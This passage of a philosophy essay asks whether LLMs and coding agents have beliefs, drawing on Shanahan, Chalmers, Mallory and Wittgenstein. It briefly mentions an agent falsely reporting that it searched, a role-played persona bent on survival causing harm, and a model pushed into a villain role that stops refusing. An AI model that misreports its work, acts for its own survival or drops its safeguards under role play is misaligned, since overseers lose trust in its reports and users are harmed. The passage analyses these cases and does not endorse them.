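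A follower of Wittgenstein will notice that "plays a part" and "pretends" are themselves psychological words. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks why a dog can't simulate pain, and whether it is too honest. His point is that a dog's life doesn't contain what pretending requires, so it makes no more sense to call the dog honest. An actor who plays Othello has his own opinion of Desdemona and a life outside the role. According to Shanahan and colleagues, the system has no opinions of its own underneath the role and is "role-play all the way down", which makes it unlike any actor. They could reply that role play is only a metaphor, and they do call it one. But then they have replaced a doubtful use of one psychological word with a figurative use of another, and the gain is that the new one is less likely to mislead.

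A more practical objection is that the agent's acts have real effects, whatever we say has the beliefs and wants. An actor playing a poisoner harms nobody, because the glass on stage contains water. If he poured real poison, nobody would say that he was only acting. When the coding agent overwrites a file, the old contents are lost, and the engineer has the same reason to intervene whether the agent believes something or plays an assistant who believes it.

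Shanahan and colleagues raise this point and largely concede it. They say that once role play affects the world, through the user or tools such as email, the distinction between playing at acting for oneself and really doing so "starts to look a little moot". A system that plays a character bent on survival could do at least as much harm as a person under a severe threat, and someone whom a chatbot has tricked into sending money would find little consolation in learning that it was only playing a role. Shanahan and colleagues still deny that the underlying system has any beliefs or goals of its own. The role-play account therefore helps describe and predict what a system does, but gives no reason to think that its behaviour is harmless.

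They also confine the account mainly to networks that have not been further trained to behave like assistants, as commercial systems have, and say it is unclear how this training affects the role-play metaphor. Beckmann and Butlin argue from later research that the training gives one character, the helpful assistant, a privileged place, so that the character is stable and recurs across conversations. They cite cases in which an assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, refuses harmful requests, while a system that researchers have pushed deeper into the part does not refuse them. If they are right, the system's behaviour is not role play all the way down, because the assistant playing Voldemort differs from Voldemort.

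### Make-believe by the user

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, also takes the speaker to be a character, but makes the user the one who pretends. This avoids the trouble about actors, because users can pretend. A doll can represent a baby without intending to, because the child who plays with it does the imagining. Mallory draws on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, in which the doll is a prop, something whose real features determine what the players should imagine. Mallory holds that a chatbot's text is also a prop, and that although the text has no literal meaning, a character has said something in the user's game.

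His main example is ELIZA, a 1960s program that played a therapist called DOCTOR. The secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with DOCTOR she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum concluded that even brief contact with a simple program could cause delusions in normal people. Mallory doubts this. If the secretary had believed that DOCTOR was a person, she would presumably also have worried about switching it off at night. He thinks she was more like someone who cries at a play and wants to do so in private.

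People can learn about the world from a game like this. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines a boot to find the town on the map. Mallory thinks that someone who reports that "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" has likewise said something literally false, but his friends will still get to the cinema on time. In the same way, it would be false that anything thinks the file has been deleted, but the engineer's colleague would still learn from her remark what the software was about to do.

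Mallory argues that most people who talk to chatbots are making believe, partly because he thinks the only alternative is the less charitable view that they are deluded. But someone may use a word in an extended sense without being deluded or pretending, and Mallory gives no separate argument against that. He also can't use fictionalism to show that chatbots have no beliefs. He would first have to establish that they have none, because one of his reasons for calling their text meaningless is that meaning requires intentions or beliefs, which he takes them to lack.

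The engineer's sentence raises a further problem, though it matters less to someone who only wants to know when a film starts. She uses "thinks" to explain why the agent is rebuilding the file. If a fictional character does the thinking and a program does the rebuilding, the belief and the action it explains belong to different things. Othello's jealousy explains what Othello does to Desdemona, but not why a stagehand moves the bed. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* similarly points out that Frodo, the hero of *The Lord of the Rings*, never responds to what a reader says, whereas a language model does respond to its user. Mallory can reply that the prop does the responding, and that talking about the character is a convenient way to keep track of the prop. The engineer's remark would then still be useful, but "because it thinks the file has been deleted" would no longer give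 anything's reason for acting.

### Chalmers's candidates

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, asks what users are in contact with when they use a chat system. He speaks of "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which lets him look for their bearer without assuming that it has a mind. As Beckmann and Butlin report, he wants the bearer to be a single unified system that really processes what the user types and produces the replies, lasts through the conversation, and has reasonably coherent beliefs and desires. The beliefs and desires that a theorist gives it should also be the ones that it appears to have. He compares several candidates:

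- **The model**, meaning the abstract function that the weights and the design of the network define. People do name models when they say what an AI thinks, and the model is what all its conversations have in common. But an abstract function need not run anywhere, it doesn't change as a conversation goes on, and a model's behaviour differs wildly from one context to another.
- **The physical instance**, the hardware that runs the model. Unlike a function, hardware exists in a particular place and does something. But a provider may handle one message in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, so the user would be talking to three things in turn. The same chip may also be serving many other users.
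- **The virtual instance**, the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. This keeps the engineer's session apart from her colleague's and survives a move to another data centre. But some services switch between models in the middle of a conversation, and each switch would bring in a new bearer.
- **The thread**, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. Chalmers prefers this candidate because it lasts through a change of model. The price is a bearer that may be scattered across several machines and several networks.
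- **The persona**, or character. A persona is more unified psychologically than a whole conversation in which the system's apparent values change. But one conversation can then contain several bearers, and Chalmers does not favour dividing it up in this way.

A thing can be real even if it is spread across many machines. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* takes an example from Chalmers, the shopping cart on Amazon's website, which also depends on machines around the world. The post concludes that such virtual things are as real as everyday ones, though in a different way.

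Beckmann and Butlin think Chalmers should have stopped at the virtual instance. When a service changes models during a conversation, the new network can't use the old one's internal states. It reads the transcript from the beginning and builds up its own. If the old network was preparing to end a line of verse with "rabbit", the new one may prepare a different rhyme. They infer that the conversation has two minds, one after the other. They also take seriously two alternative bearers based on personas. One is the part of a conversation in which a single persona is active, and the other is whatever in the model produces that persona wherever it appears.

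Suppose the provider replaces the model while the engineer is at lunch. The new model reads the log and carries on rebuilding the file, and she says, "It still thinks it's been deleted." She has the same grounds for saying so as before lunch, and the same correction will work. If the grounds for ascribing a belief lie in what is said and done, as Wittgenstein held, she can properly say "still", and the thread fits her usage better. Someone who identifies the belief with an internal state has reason to agree with Beckmann and Butlin, though it is disputed whether internal states settle such questions.

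The choice also helps us decide whether the agent had forgotten the engineer's Friday correction when it made the same mistake on Monday. If "it" is a thread, Monday's session is a new thread that nobody has told anything. Saying that it has forgotten would be like blaming a new colleague for ignoring what she told his predecessor. If "it" is the product she has been using all month, "forgotten" is more natural, and she may reasonably complain about its memory.

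### Is there a single bearer?

All these proposals look for something that has the belief. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks no such thing lasts through a conversation. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect each run of the network to the one before, and that this is too little to make one continuing subject. He calls the apparent partner in the conversation a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also passes on a great deal of information from its earlier processing, including something like plans.

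In *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, Khadangi (2026) considers the sentence "The AI is afraid that it will be shut down." Before anyone discusses fear, Khadangi asks which physical process "the AI" picks out, when that process begins and ends, which later process would count as the same one, which component has the fear, and what "it" refers to once there are copies and restarts. A model, a database, a scheduler, some tools and a cloud service may together produce continuous text under one name. Khadangi compares the mistake of treating them as a single thing to that of Ryle's visitor to Oxford, and suggests that the unity may belong mainly to the interface.

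Khadangi's paper is mostly about consciousness, and these questions are hard to avoid when discussing conscious states such as fear. If something suffers at the thought of being shut down, it matters a great deal what that thing is and how many of them there are. We need to know less to say that something has a belief. When a newspaper reports that a bank thinks interest rates will fall, readers understand it without knowing which committee or computer in the bank made the forecast. They do need to know which bank it is and what it has said and done about interest rates. The engineer can supply the same kind of information by pointing to the session on her screen.

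"It" does not have to refer to the same thing every time. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) argue in *Counting (on) large language models* that much of the literature takes for granted what counts as one language model, and they propose four levels at which to count. Beckmann and Butlin also allow that there may be no single correct answer. If the engineer asks the provider's support desk, "Does it know about the new file format?", she is asking about the model that all its customers use. If she turns back to her screen and says, "It thinks the file has been deleted", she means the agent in this session, and an answer about the model would not tell her whether to stop the agent.

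## When does Shanahan think "believes" is the right word?

When the engineer says "It thinks the file has been deleted", she means the agent in her session, including its tools. Murray Shanahan, who works on AI at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, would object if she said this about the network alone. His objections weaken as a system becomes better able to find things out for itself. He set out this view in *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and has since clarified it and applied it to newer systems.

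### Bob and BOT

Shanahan imagines Alice asking Bob, whom she has known for years, which country is south of Rwanda. He says, "I think it's Burundi." Bob is often wrong about such things, so she also asks BOT, a question-answering program built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Alice might now say that both knew. Shanahan asks whether "knew" means the same thing in each case.

Bob realises that the question comes from Alice and that his answer will affect what she believes. He has a fair idea of what she already knows, and he means to tell her something. He can check his answer by looking in a book, searching the web, asking somebody who knows the region, or arguing it out with Alice. Any of these might show that he is wrong, and he and Alice agree on what would show that.

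BOT has access only to the conversation, and its network computes a likely continuation of the text that ends with Alice's question. Shanahan doesn't mind if Alice remarks casually that BOT knew the answer, just as people say that a phone thinks it is in the car park. He regards this as taking the intentional stance, Dennett's term for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. This does no harm with a phone or a watch, because nobody takes the words seriously enough to try to correct the device by talking to it. He is more cautious about language models, because telling one to "think step by step" does improve its answers to reasoning problems, which makes it very tempting to see the model as like a person.

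He therefore asks whether BOT has beliefs "properly speaking", and answers no. He gives one reason for the network and another for the program as a whole.

### Twinkle, twinkle

Suppose a user gives a bare model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", and it continues with "Neil Armstrong". Given "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", it continues with "the Shire". Given "Twinkle, twinkle", it continues with "little star". Shanahan points out that these answers are right for different reasons. Armstrong really walked on the Moon, Frodo returned to the Shire only in Tolkien's story, and "little star" is right only because those words come next in the rhyme. But the network calculates likely continuations in all three cases. Shanahan argues that although we treat sentences that state facts as special, the network processes them like any others.

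Shanahan is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that the network knows which words tend to follow which. But he calls it a profound category mistake to confuse knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. In the rhyme, for example, you can know that "little" comes after "Twinkle, twinkle", but you can't know *that twinkle twinkle little*, because those words don't form a claim.

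This shows that knowing which word comes next differs from knowing a fact, but it doesn't rule out knowing both. A schoolgirl may know the rhyme by heart and also know where Burundi is, and she may have learned both by repetition. Shanahan therefore needs a further reason to deny that the bare model knows any geography. His reason is that it can't look anything up or ask anyone, so it has no means of using the concepts of truth and falsehood as we do, and in his view it makes no judgements at all.

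Shanahan writes that it at least makes sense to think of the whole system as having beliefs, and that "There is no category error here." He still thinks that BOT has none, because it doesn't share our world and so can't take a full part in what he calls the human language game of truth. This implies that it is senseless to say that the network believes something, but merely false to say it of BOT. It could be true of a better-equipped program, and Shanahan says explicitly that he isn't ruling this out. So he doesn't treat a thinking machine as nonsense, like a coloured number, except perhaps in the case of the network alone.

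### What "not literally" means

Many readers took him to mean something stronger. *critique of some recent philosophy of llms minds*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, complained about "categorical reductionist statements" that lean on the fact that models predict the next token. In his 2024 clarification, Shanahan replied that he had not meant to make a reductionist claim and wished he had chosen his words more carefully. When he writes that language models do not literally have beliefs, he wants readers to take this as shorthand for saying that "belief" is not always an appropriate word for what a model says, even where it would be appropriate if a person said the same thing. He dislikes philosophical claims about what things really are and prefers to ask how people use words, or should use them.

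Shanahan had already made a similar point in a footnote to the 2022 paper, where he explains that to ask whether a thing "really" has beliefs is to ask whether we would still want to use the word once we knew more about the thing. He returned to "really" in May 2026, in a lecture at the University of London that PhilEvents' *Philosophy of AI Conference 2026* lists as a keynote. The transcript in ChainCatcher's *Key Takeaways* (2026) reads like a machine translation, so his exact wording is uncertain, but his examples are clear enough. His wife may say that the satnav thinks they are in the car park. If someone asks whether it really thinks so, she can answer that it has no idea what a car park is, or a car. In answering the question, people say which of the usual implications of "thinks" don't hold.

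Calling a remark "not appropriate" can mean that it is senseless, false, or true but misleading. Shanahan mostly objects that talk of belief is misleading. A colleague who hears that BOT believes something will wrongly expect that BOT could check it. On this reading, "believes" is the right word to the extent that the other things we would go on to say about BOT are also true, such as that it could find out it was mistaken.

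He also softens what he says about the bare model. In 2024 he finds it "misleading" to speak of the beliefs of something completely passive, because this use is "too far from the word's original home for comfort". Unlike a category error, distance from a word's original home is a matter of degree, so by 2024 he could object to ascribing beliefs even to the bare model without calling it a category error.

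### From the bare model to a robot

Shanahan's 2024 note ranks systems by how many caveats a careful speaker would have to add to "believes". The word fits the bare model least because the model doesn't do anything, and he thinks the idea of belief is inseparable from behaviour. Friedman and Duede's *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) similarly argues that researchers who look for belief-like states inside models need to start from behaviour.

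A chat system does things, so we can describe its behavior. Shanahan thinks it natural to tell a colleague that ChatGPT knows she is a computer scientist but thinks she wrote some paper he has never heard of. This helps her make sense of what ChatGPT says next, and it is much easier than talking about weights and strings of text. But he wouldn't yet use "belief" in its full sense for a chat system. If someone asks whether a pot is full, a person can walk over, look in and report that it is empty, even if she had thought it was full. Shanahan thinks the word "belief" originally belongs in situations like this, where someone finds something out by engaging with the world and adjusts what she says and does. A chat system could produce the sentence "The pot is full", but it can't check by looking in the pot.

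If the system accepts images, the user can send it a photograph of the pot, and its answer can now be right or wrong about something other than text. In 2022, Shanahan worried that the words might still be connected to the picture in the wrong way. A system that says "This is a picture of a dog" may be responding to a kennel, because kennels and dogs often appear in pictures together. He imagined a better system that forms hypotheses about an image and checks them, perhaps by asking a person. It then adjusts its network so that it stops making statements that turned out false. Talk of belief would be less of a problem for that system. But someone else still has to take the photograph, and if it shows the pot from the side, the system can't walk round and look inside.

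Shanahan holds that nothing counts as a belief about the world unless the believer can revise its beliefs in the light of evidence from the world. Tools let a system look things up, and it doesn't control what comes back. In 2022 he raised the possibility of a system that consults Wikipedia, but moved straight on to how different such systems are from people. In the 2024 *Communications of the ACM* version of *Talking about Large Language Models*, he concedes that the ability to consult outside sources gives a system some access to a reality against which its words can be measured. "Belief" is then "a little less misleading", because we could expect the system to look for evidence and change its mind.

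Systems with a body, either a robot's or an avatar's in a simulated world, are at the top of the ranking. Shanahan's example from 2022 is SayCan, a robot that does household tasks such as clearing up a spill. Its language model suggests useful steps, such as finding a sponge, while a separate module uses the robot's sensors to judge which steps are possible at that moment. The robot takes the step that rates best for usefulness and feasibility together, so its words help connect what it perceives with what it does. But the language model learned from text alone, not by talking to people while doing things with them, and the robot can say and do very little.

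For this reason both versions of the paper advise as much caution about systems with bodies as about systems without them. That fits badly with the 2024 note, in which the need for caution lessens at every step of the ranking. The two would contradict each other if the ranking were strict. It makes more sense as a rough guide, because it combines three things that can vary separately: how much a system can find out, how much it can do, and how closely it resembles a person. A robot that can only look for sponges may give us less reason to speak of belief than an agent with no body that can search a library.

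### What an agent can check now

The systems that Shanahan described in 2022 are now out of date. According to ChainCatcher, his 2026 lecture described agents that browse the web, read and send email, change files on the user's computer and write code. Some start up at intervals and carry out a list of instructions. He imagined a user saying that an agent had found a book the user had long been looking for, emailed the seller and negotiated the price. *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides for a talk, dates the change to 2025 and names three advances: tasks that last for hours, access to files, databases and the web, and self-correction. The slides describe the same kind of system, though they are weak evidence of how well it works.

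The engineer's coding agent belongs to this generation. So far she has corrected it, but suppose she says nothing and the agent searches the whole project for report.csv before rebuilding anything. It finds the file in another folder, writes that the file was moved, not deleted, and continues with the original. The agent has changed both what it says and what it does because of what it found. The same thing happens in the pot example, except that the pot example also involves walking. If she had asked BOT where the file was, it could only have produced a likely sentence.

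She can also test for the trouble with the kennel by putting the file back and having the agent look again, or by leaving a file called report_old.csv where report.csv used to be. If what the agent says tracks the right file through changes like these, the agent isn't just responding to something that usually goes with the file.

An agent may fail to look for the file, as in the original story, where it saw one listing, concluded that the file was gone and started rebuilding it. But people also act on beliefs they could easily have checked, and we don't take this to show that they had no beliefs. It would count more heavily against saying that the agent has beliefs if it found the file and kept rebuilding it anyway, or if it wrote that it had searched when it hadn't. Users can find out how often an agent does either of these things, and the rate may differ between agents.

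In the lecture, as ChainCatcher reports it, Shanahan says that he is now less resistant to using "belief" for today's systems and needs fewer qualifications than he used to. This is consistent with the 2024 version of his paper, where he had already written that the word would become more applicable as developers built models into more complex systems. He still believes that no present technology has agency in the sense that a living thing does, acting on its own behalf to keep itself going. So he seems willing to loosen his restrictions on "believes" without waiting for machines that have interests of their own, which Beran thought a thinking being must have.

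*AI Wellbeing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about agents by surveying philosophical theories of belief and desire. It finds that a wide range of these theories imply that agents built on language models can have both, though a theory that defines belief by how human minds in particular work may not. Shanahan's argument needs only the observation that we can increasingly say of an agent the further things we would say of a person who believed the same thing, so he doesn't have to choose among these theories.

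An agent now meets most of Shanahan's standard for anything it can investigate with its tools, but it may not meet the standard at all for other things. If the engineer asks her coding agent whether the pot in her kitchen is full, it can't check any more than BOT can. So the caveats she needs depend on what the supposed belief is about as well as on the kind of system. She needs rather few to say "It thinks the file has been deleted", because the agent can check that.

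### Does predicting words rule out believing?

Some people think an agent can't have beliefs, however many tools it has, because its network still predicts tokens. In 2022 Shanahan wrote that a bare model doesn't "really" know anything because sequence prediction is all it does at a fundamental level. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, use him as their example of someone who goes too far in reducing language models to next-token prediction.

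Grzankowski and colleagues ask why anyone who wants to be hard-headed should say that a language model only predicts tokens, when one could go further and say that it only multiplies numbers. They answer that developers adjust those numbers until the network is good at predicting the next word, so prediction is what it is for. By the same reasoning, they say, it is also for answering questions, giving advice and the other things developers then train it to do. They think language models are like Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children played with it, and the manufacturer began selling it as a toy, with new colours and moulds, so now it is a toy. WD-40, by contrast, was designed to displace water. Plenty of people use it as a lubricant, but Grzankowski and colleagues find little evidence that the company has changed the basic product to suit them, so they say it is still only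 a water displacer.

Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that describing a language model only as predicting tokens leaves out things we want to explain. A system trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice would both predict tokens. That doesn't explain why the baseball system can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but can't give much advice on whisking an egg. They compare this with trying to explain evolution entirely in terms of genes, which leaves out how the genes work together in an organism. To explain what a language model can do, we also have to mention the larger patterns it has learned, in sentences and paragraphs as well as single words.

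Shanahan's 2022 paper takes a different view of further training. Suppose a network, given "Boris Frump is a", is equally likely to continue with a compliment or an obscenity. After training on people's preferences, it continues with "a well-known politician". Shanahan thinks this training has only made words that the raters would approve of more probable. But he also imagines an astronomical number of raters who start with random text and, by approving and disapproving, eventually produce a network much like an ordinary one. He concludes that what the final product is like matters more than how it came about. If so, the fact that developers trained a network to predict words can't by itself show that a system built on it has no beliefs, and the fact that they later trained it to give advice can't show that it has some. Shanahan's conclusion is therefore also an objection to the argument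 from Play-Doh.

In his 2024 reply, Shanahan denies that he ever meant language models are "just" next-token predictors, and says he should have written that tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction, not "reduced to" it. His ranking supports this, because the robot at the top also contains a network that predicts tokens. If prediction ruled out belief, adding cameras and arms could make no difference.

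*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that an AI predicts tokens at the same level at which a person predicts what she will sense next, and that at levels where this is a poor description of the person, it is a poor description of the AI too. The argument doesn't depend on whether brains work by prediction. "Her neurons are firing" and "She believes it will rain" can both be true of the same person.

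None of this shows that language models have beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether models are sensitive to the meaning of words, and a thing can have the job of answering a question without believing its answer, as a talking clock does when it tells people the time. Their argument removes a bad reason for denying that the agent has beliefs, but leaves the better question of what the agent can find out and correct.

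### Why should the first use matter?

Shanahan judges whether "belief" applies to a system by how close the system comes to the word's "natural home", the lives of people and other animals. It isn't obvious why a word's original use should limit its later uses. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations, but it now applies to laptops in the full sense of the word.

Shanahan's best answer is that the first use explains what listeners will expect. We learned to talk about beliefs among people who share our world and our evolutionary history, so when we hear that somebody believes something, we assume a great deal about them. People didn't expect electronic computers to have human needs, but they do carry their expectations over to an agent that writes fluent English. Some of these expectations fail, for instance when the agent starts on Monday with no record of what the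 engineer told it on Friday. The first use therefore gives us a list of expectations to check, but it doesn't determine how many of them have to hold, and Shanahan doesn't say.

He also doesn't think the list is fixed. At the end of both versions of his paper, he suggests that after we have lived with such "exotic, mind-like entities" for a long time, we may come to use "believes" differently or adopt new words. According to ChainCatcher, he says in the 2026 lecture that even the core principles for using such words drift as our form of life changes. In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) think this may now be happening quickly. They write that when speakers apply mental words to AI, they often can't tell whether they are using them literally, metaphorically or in some other way. It can also be hard to say whether the change is in our concepts,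 the things we apply them to, or our criteria for applying them.

This complicates Shanahan's report that he needs fewer qualifications than before. He may need fewer because agents have become better at checking what they say, because he has spent four more years among people who talk about what chatbots think, or both. But the agent can search for report.csv and find it, and BOT couldn't have, however people talked about them.

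### Is looking in a folder enough?

When someone says "That pot. Look", she and her listener can both see the pot, and either can correct the other. The engineer and her agent share the folder in much the same way. If they disagree about where she put the file, they can both look. When Alice checks on Wikipedia that Burundi is south of Rwanda, we say that she knows it, even though she relies on what other people have written. The folder is better evidence than an encyclopaedia, because the agent can look in it directly instead of relying on somebody's report of where the file is.

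Shanahan would answer that Alice does more when she checks than update a record of which words go together. She is an animal who uses language in a world she shares with other speakers, and she can connect what she reads with the rest of that world. Suppose report.csv lists the stock in a warehouse. The engineer can drive there and count the boxes. The agent can compare the file with other files, but it can only examine what is on a computer. This seriously limits what it can find out about boxes, but it does little to show that the agent can't be wrong about where the file is, or can't discover that it was wrong.

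In the lecture, Shanahan also draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, which requires language. This would rule out dogs, which have no language. A language model has plenty of language but, without tools, almost no contact with what the language is about. Tools give it some of that contact, but a model that uses them may still lack the concept of belief.

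Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, also draws on Wittgenstein but argues that no amount of checking would help, because language models lack a position in human practice rather than an ability. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, Fenoglio holds that to make a claim is to take on a commitment. Other people may then challenge the speaker, ask for reasons and hold her responsible if she was wrong. When a person talks to a language model, only the person takes part in this practice. She decides whether the output is correct, and she or another person answers for the consequences. On this view, a more powerful model or a robot body would change nothing, because neither would give the model a position in the practice. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.

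On this view, when the agent finds report.csv and withdraws its claim, something has caused its output to change, but it has not taken back a commitment. This is partly right. If the agent overwrites the wrong file, the engineer, not the agent, will have to explain it to her boss. That is a good reason to deny that the agent has promised anything or is to blame, but a weaker reason to deny that it thinks the file has been deleted. A dog that waits at the front door while its owner comes in at the back thinks she will come in at the front, even though nobody holds the dog responsible for its mistake.

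## Is such talk a figure of speech or a secondary sense?

Suppose someone asks an engineer whether her agent *really* thinks the file has been deleted, and she answers that it's only a manner of speaking. Her answer doesn't settle whether "thinks" is a metaphor, which she could replace with plainer words, or has what Wittgenstein called a secondary sense, which she could express only by using that word.

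### Fat Wednesday and the doll's pain

Wittgenstein explains the idea of a secondary sense in *Philosophy of Psychology – A Fragment*, which older editions print as the second part of *Philosophical Investigations*. He asks whether the reader would rather call Wednesday fat and Tuesday lean, or the other way round. In the passage, which the philosophy blog Language Goes on Holiday (2013) quotes, he says he inclines "decisively" towards a fat Wednesday. He is using "fat" differently, but he says it keeps its familiar meaning. If someone asked him what the word meant, he would have to explain it in the usual way, by pointing to a fat man or a fat cat, because pointing to Wednesday wouldn't explain it. A child who couldn't yet tell fat animals from thin ones wouldn't understand the question about Wednesday.

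The other main example comes from section 282 of *Philosophical Investigations*, where Wittgenstein observes that children at play say a doll is in pain. He calls this use of the word secondary, and asks the reader to imagine people who said only of dolls that they were in pain, and who pitied only dolls. A girl who bandages her doll's arm has fallen over before and has seen her brother cry. The imagined people also bandage and soothe their dolls, but they never connect this with anyone who is hurt, and it is hard to see why we should call what they feel pity. Wittgenstein compares them to children who have never heard of railways and learn to play trains from other children. They could learn all the moves, but the game wouldn't make the same kind of sense to them.

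Marchesin, in *The Philosophical Significance of Secondary Uses of Language in Wittgenstein's Later Philosophy*, points out that these examples differ, because children decide that the doll is in pain but nobody decides that Wednesday is fat. Marchesin concludes that secondary uses have no single purpose, and that Wittgenstein draws the distinction to clear up particular confusions. In section 282, Wittgenstein is answering someone who argues that pain must have nothing to do with how a creature behaves, since dolls and pots can be in pain in games and stories. It would be just as wrong to argue that thinking must have nothing to do with being alive, since people say software thinks.

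### Diamond on metaphor

The American philosopher Cora Diamond distinguished such uses from metaphor in her essay "Secondary Sense" (1966–67) and applied the idea to ethics. Her example of a metaphor is that man is the cancer of the planet. As Marchesin explains, someone who says this could make the same point, less vividly, by saying that human beings are an invasive species that destroys ecosystems. A person who calls Wednesday fat can't paraphrase the remark in this way. On Diamond's account, if we ask what he means by "fat", he can only give the ordinary explanation of the word.

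Treating the remark as a simile doesn't help either. If Wednesday is *like* something fat, we can ask in what respect, and the speaker has no answer. Wittgenstein makes a similar point about his remark that for him the vowel *e* is yellow. Saying that *e* "corresponds to" yellow would be just as odd as saying that it "is" yellow, and would no longer say what he meant, which was that *e* is yellow. Nor is "fat" ambiguous in the way "bank" is, because no other word would do for Wednesday, whereas we could rename river banks and lose nothing.

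Kindi (2009), in *Second Thoughts on Wittgenstein's Secondary Sense*, objects that Diamond relies too much on paraphrase. According to Kindi, Wittgenstein's own contrast is that a speaker can choose whether to use a metaphor but has to use "yellow" to say what he means about the vowel. Paraphrase is also an unreliable guide to metaphor. In Marchesin's example, "Juliet is the sun", we can explain that she is the centre of Romeo's life and lights it up, but "centre" and "lights up" are figurative too. So a sentence without a plain paraphrase may still be a metaphor, although a sentence that has one isn't a case of secondary sense.

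A more radical objection comes from Wittusen (2001), who argues in *The importance of nonsense* that secondary uses are "utterly devoid of linguistic sense". If that is right, defending the engineer by saying that she uses "thinks" in a secondary sense concedes that she is talking nonsense. Kindi replies that Wittgenstein never says this about any of his examples, and that he holds that the words keep their familiar meanings. Language Goes on Holiday discusses the related case of a man who agrees that his own ethical and religious remarks are nonsense, and suggests that it matters what a speaker acknowledges that he means. The engineer would not acknowledge that her remark is nonsense, and would point to the log instead.

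### The phone, the sad chatbot and the missing file

Diamond's account, with Kindi's correction, suggests three questions to ask about a remark:

- Can the speaker say the same thing in other words, without using synonyms?
- Could someone understand the remark without already knowing how to use the word in its primary way?
- Does the speaker insist on this very word?

Neither Wittgenstein nor Diamond put these questions to talk about software, so the answers that follow are not theirs.

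A driver who says "My phone thinks we're in the car park" is using a figure of speech. He could instead say that the map shows the car in the car park, and his passengers would learn everything they needed, including why the directions are wrong. If one of them objected that phones don't think, he would give up the word without feeling he had lost anything.

A man who talks to a chatbot in the evenings says, "It's sad tonight." Its replies have been short and keep returning to things that have ended. Asked whether he means that it is producing words sad people often use, he says no, because a textbook on depression is full of such words and isn't sad. He might accept "melancholy" or "downcast", but those are near synonyms. People similarly call a tune plaintive, and Marchesin reports that many writers on art treat such descriptions as secondary uses. The man also didn't decide to hear the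 replies as sad. Mollema mentions a similar case, a 1944 animation of moving triangles that viewers can't help describing in psychological terms.

So "It's sad tonight" looks like a secondary use, as long as the man is describing the chatbot's replies as he might describe a tune. If he means that the chatbot is suffering and needs comfort, he is making a claim that may be false. We can often tell which he means from what he does. A girl who has comforted her doll goes down to supper and forgets about it, but if the man stays up all night so that the chatbot won't be alone, he isn't speaking of it as he would of a tune.

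The engineer's remark is harder to place. She could try several ways of saying "It thinks the file has been deleted" without "thinks":

- "It has written that the file seems to have been deleted." This is true, but it would also be true if the agent had copied the sentence from an old error message. It doesn't explain why the agent is rebuilding the file. And if the log contained only commands, with no commentary, there would be no such sentence to report, though she could still see what the agent thought from the commands.
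- "The network gives a high probability to words that mean the file has been deleted." It would also do so if she had asked for a short story about a lost file. And her colleague could no longer answer, "Then it's wrong." The words may be very probable wherever report.csv is.
- "It will carry on as though the file had been deleted until something shows otherwise." This is much closer, because it covers what the agent will do and how to stop it. But suppose she is running a recovery drill and has told the agent to leave report.csv alone and practise rebuilding it. The agent carries on as though the file had been deleted, and she wouldn't say that it thinks so. To rule out the drill, she would have to add that the agent isn't pretending, or that it takes the file to be gone, and then she is using psychological words again.
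- "It will create a new file, it won't search the other folders, and it will mention the loss in its summary." She could make this list longer, but she couldn't finish it. If she gave the agent an email account, it might also write to the person who looks after the backups. "It thinks the file has been deleted" already prepares her colleague for that, and the list doesn't.

All of these paraphrases lose something, which counts against reading "thinks" as a metaphor. But the engineer doesn't insist on "thinks" the way Wittgenstein insists on "yellow". If her colleague asks, "You mean it'll carry on as though the file had gone?", she will agree. There is no drill today, so the difference between thinking the file has gone and acting as though it had doesn't matter to either of them. She can do without the word for a particular purpose, even though she can't define it in other terms.

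Paraphrases also fail when we talk about people. "She believes it will rain" doesn't mean that she has said so, since she may have been reading a line from a play. Nor does it mean that she will act as though it were going to rain, since she may be rehearsing the play. No list of what she will do is complete, because that depends on what else she wants and believes. Yet nobody concludes that her husband is speaking figuratively, or in a secondary sense, when he tells the neighbour what she believes. We should therefore also expect the paraphrases to fail if the engineer is speaking literally, so their failure doesn't show whether she is using "thinks" literally or in a secondary sense.

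The question about dependence is more useful here. We can imagine people who say "thinks" only of software agents and talk about one another in some other way. They say "It thinks the file has gone" when an agent has seen a listing without the file and has started to rebuild it. They then expect the agent to overwrite things, and they stop saying that it thinks so once it has found the file. They would lack much of what we associate with thinking, but they would have a use for the word that helped them in their work. The people who pity only dolls have no such use for "pain". This suggests that the engineer's remark depends less on the primary use than the girl's does. The engineer learned the word from talk about people, but everyone learns most words in one kind of case before using them in others.

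### Ambiguity, metonymy and machine learning

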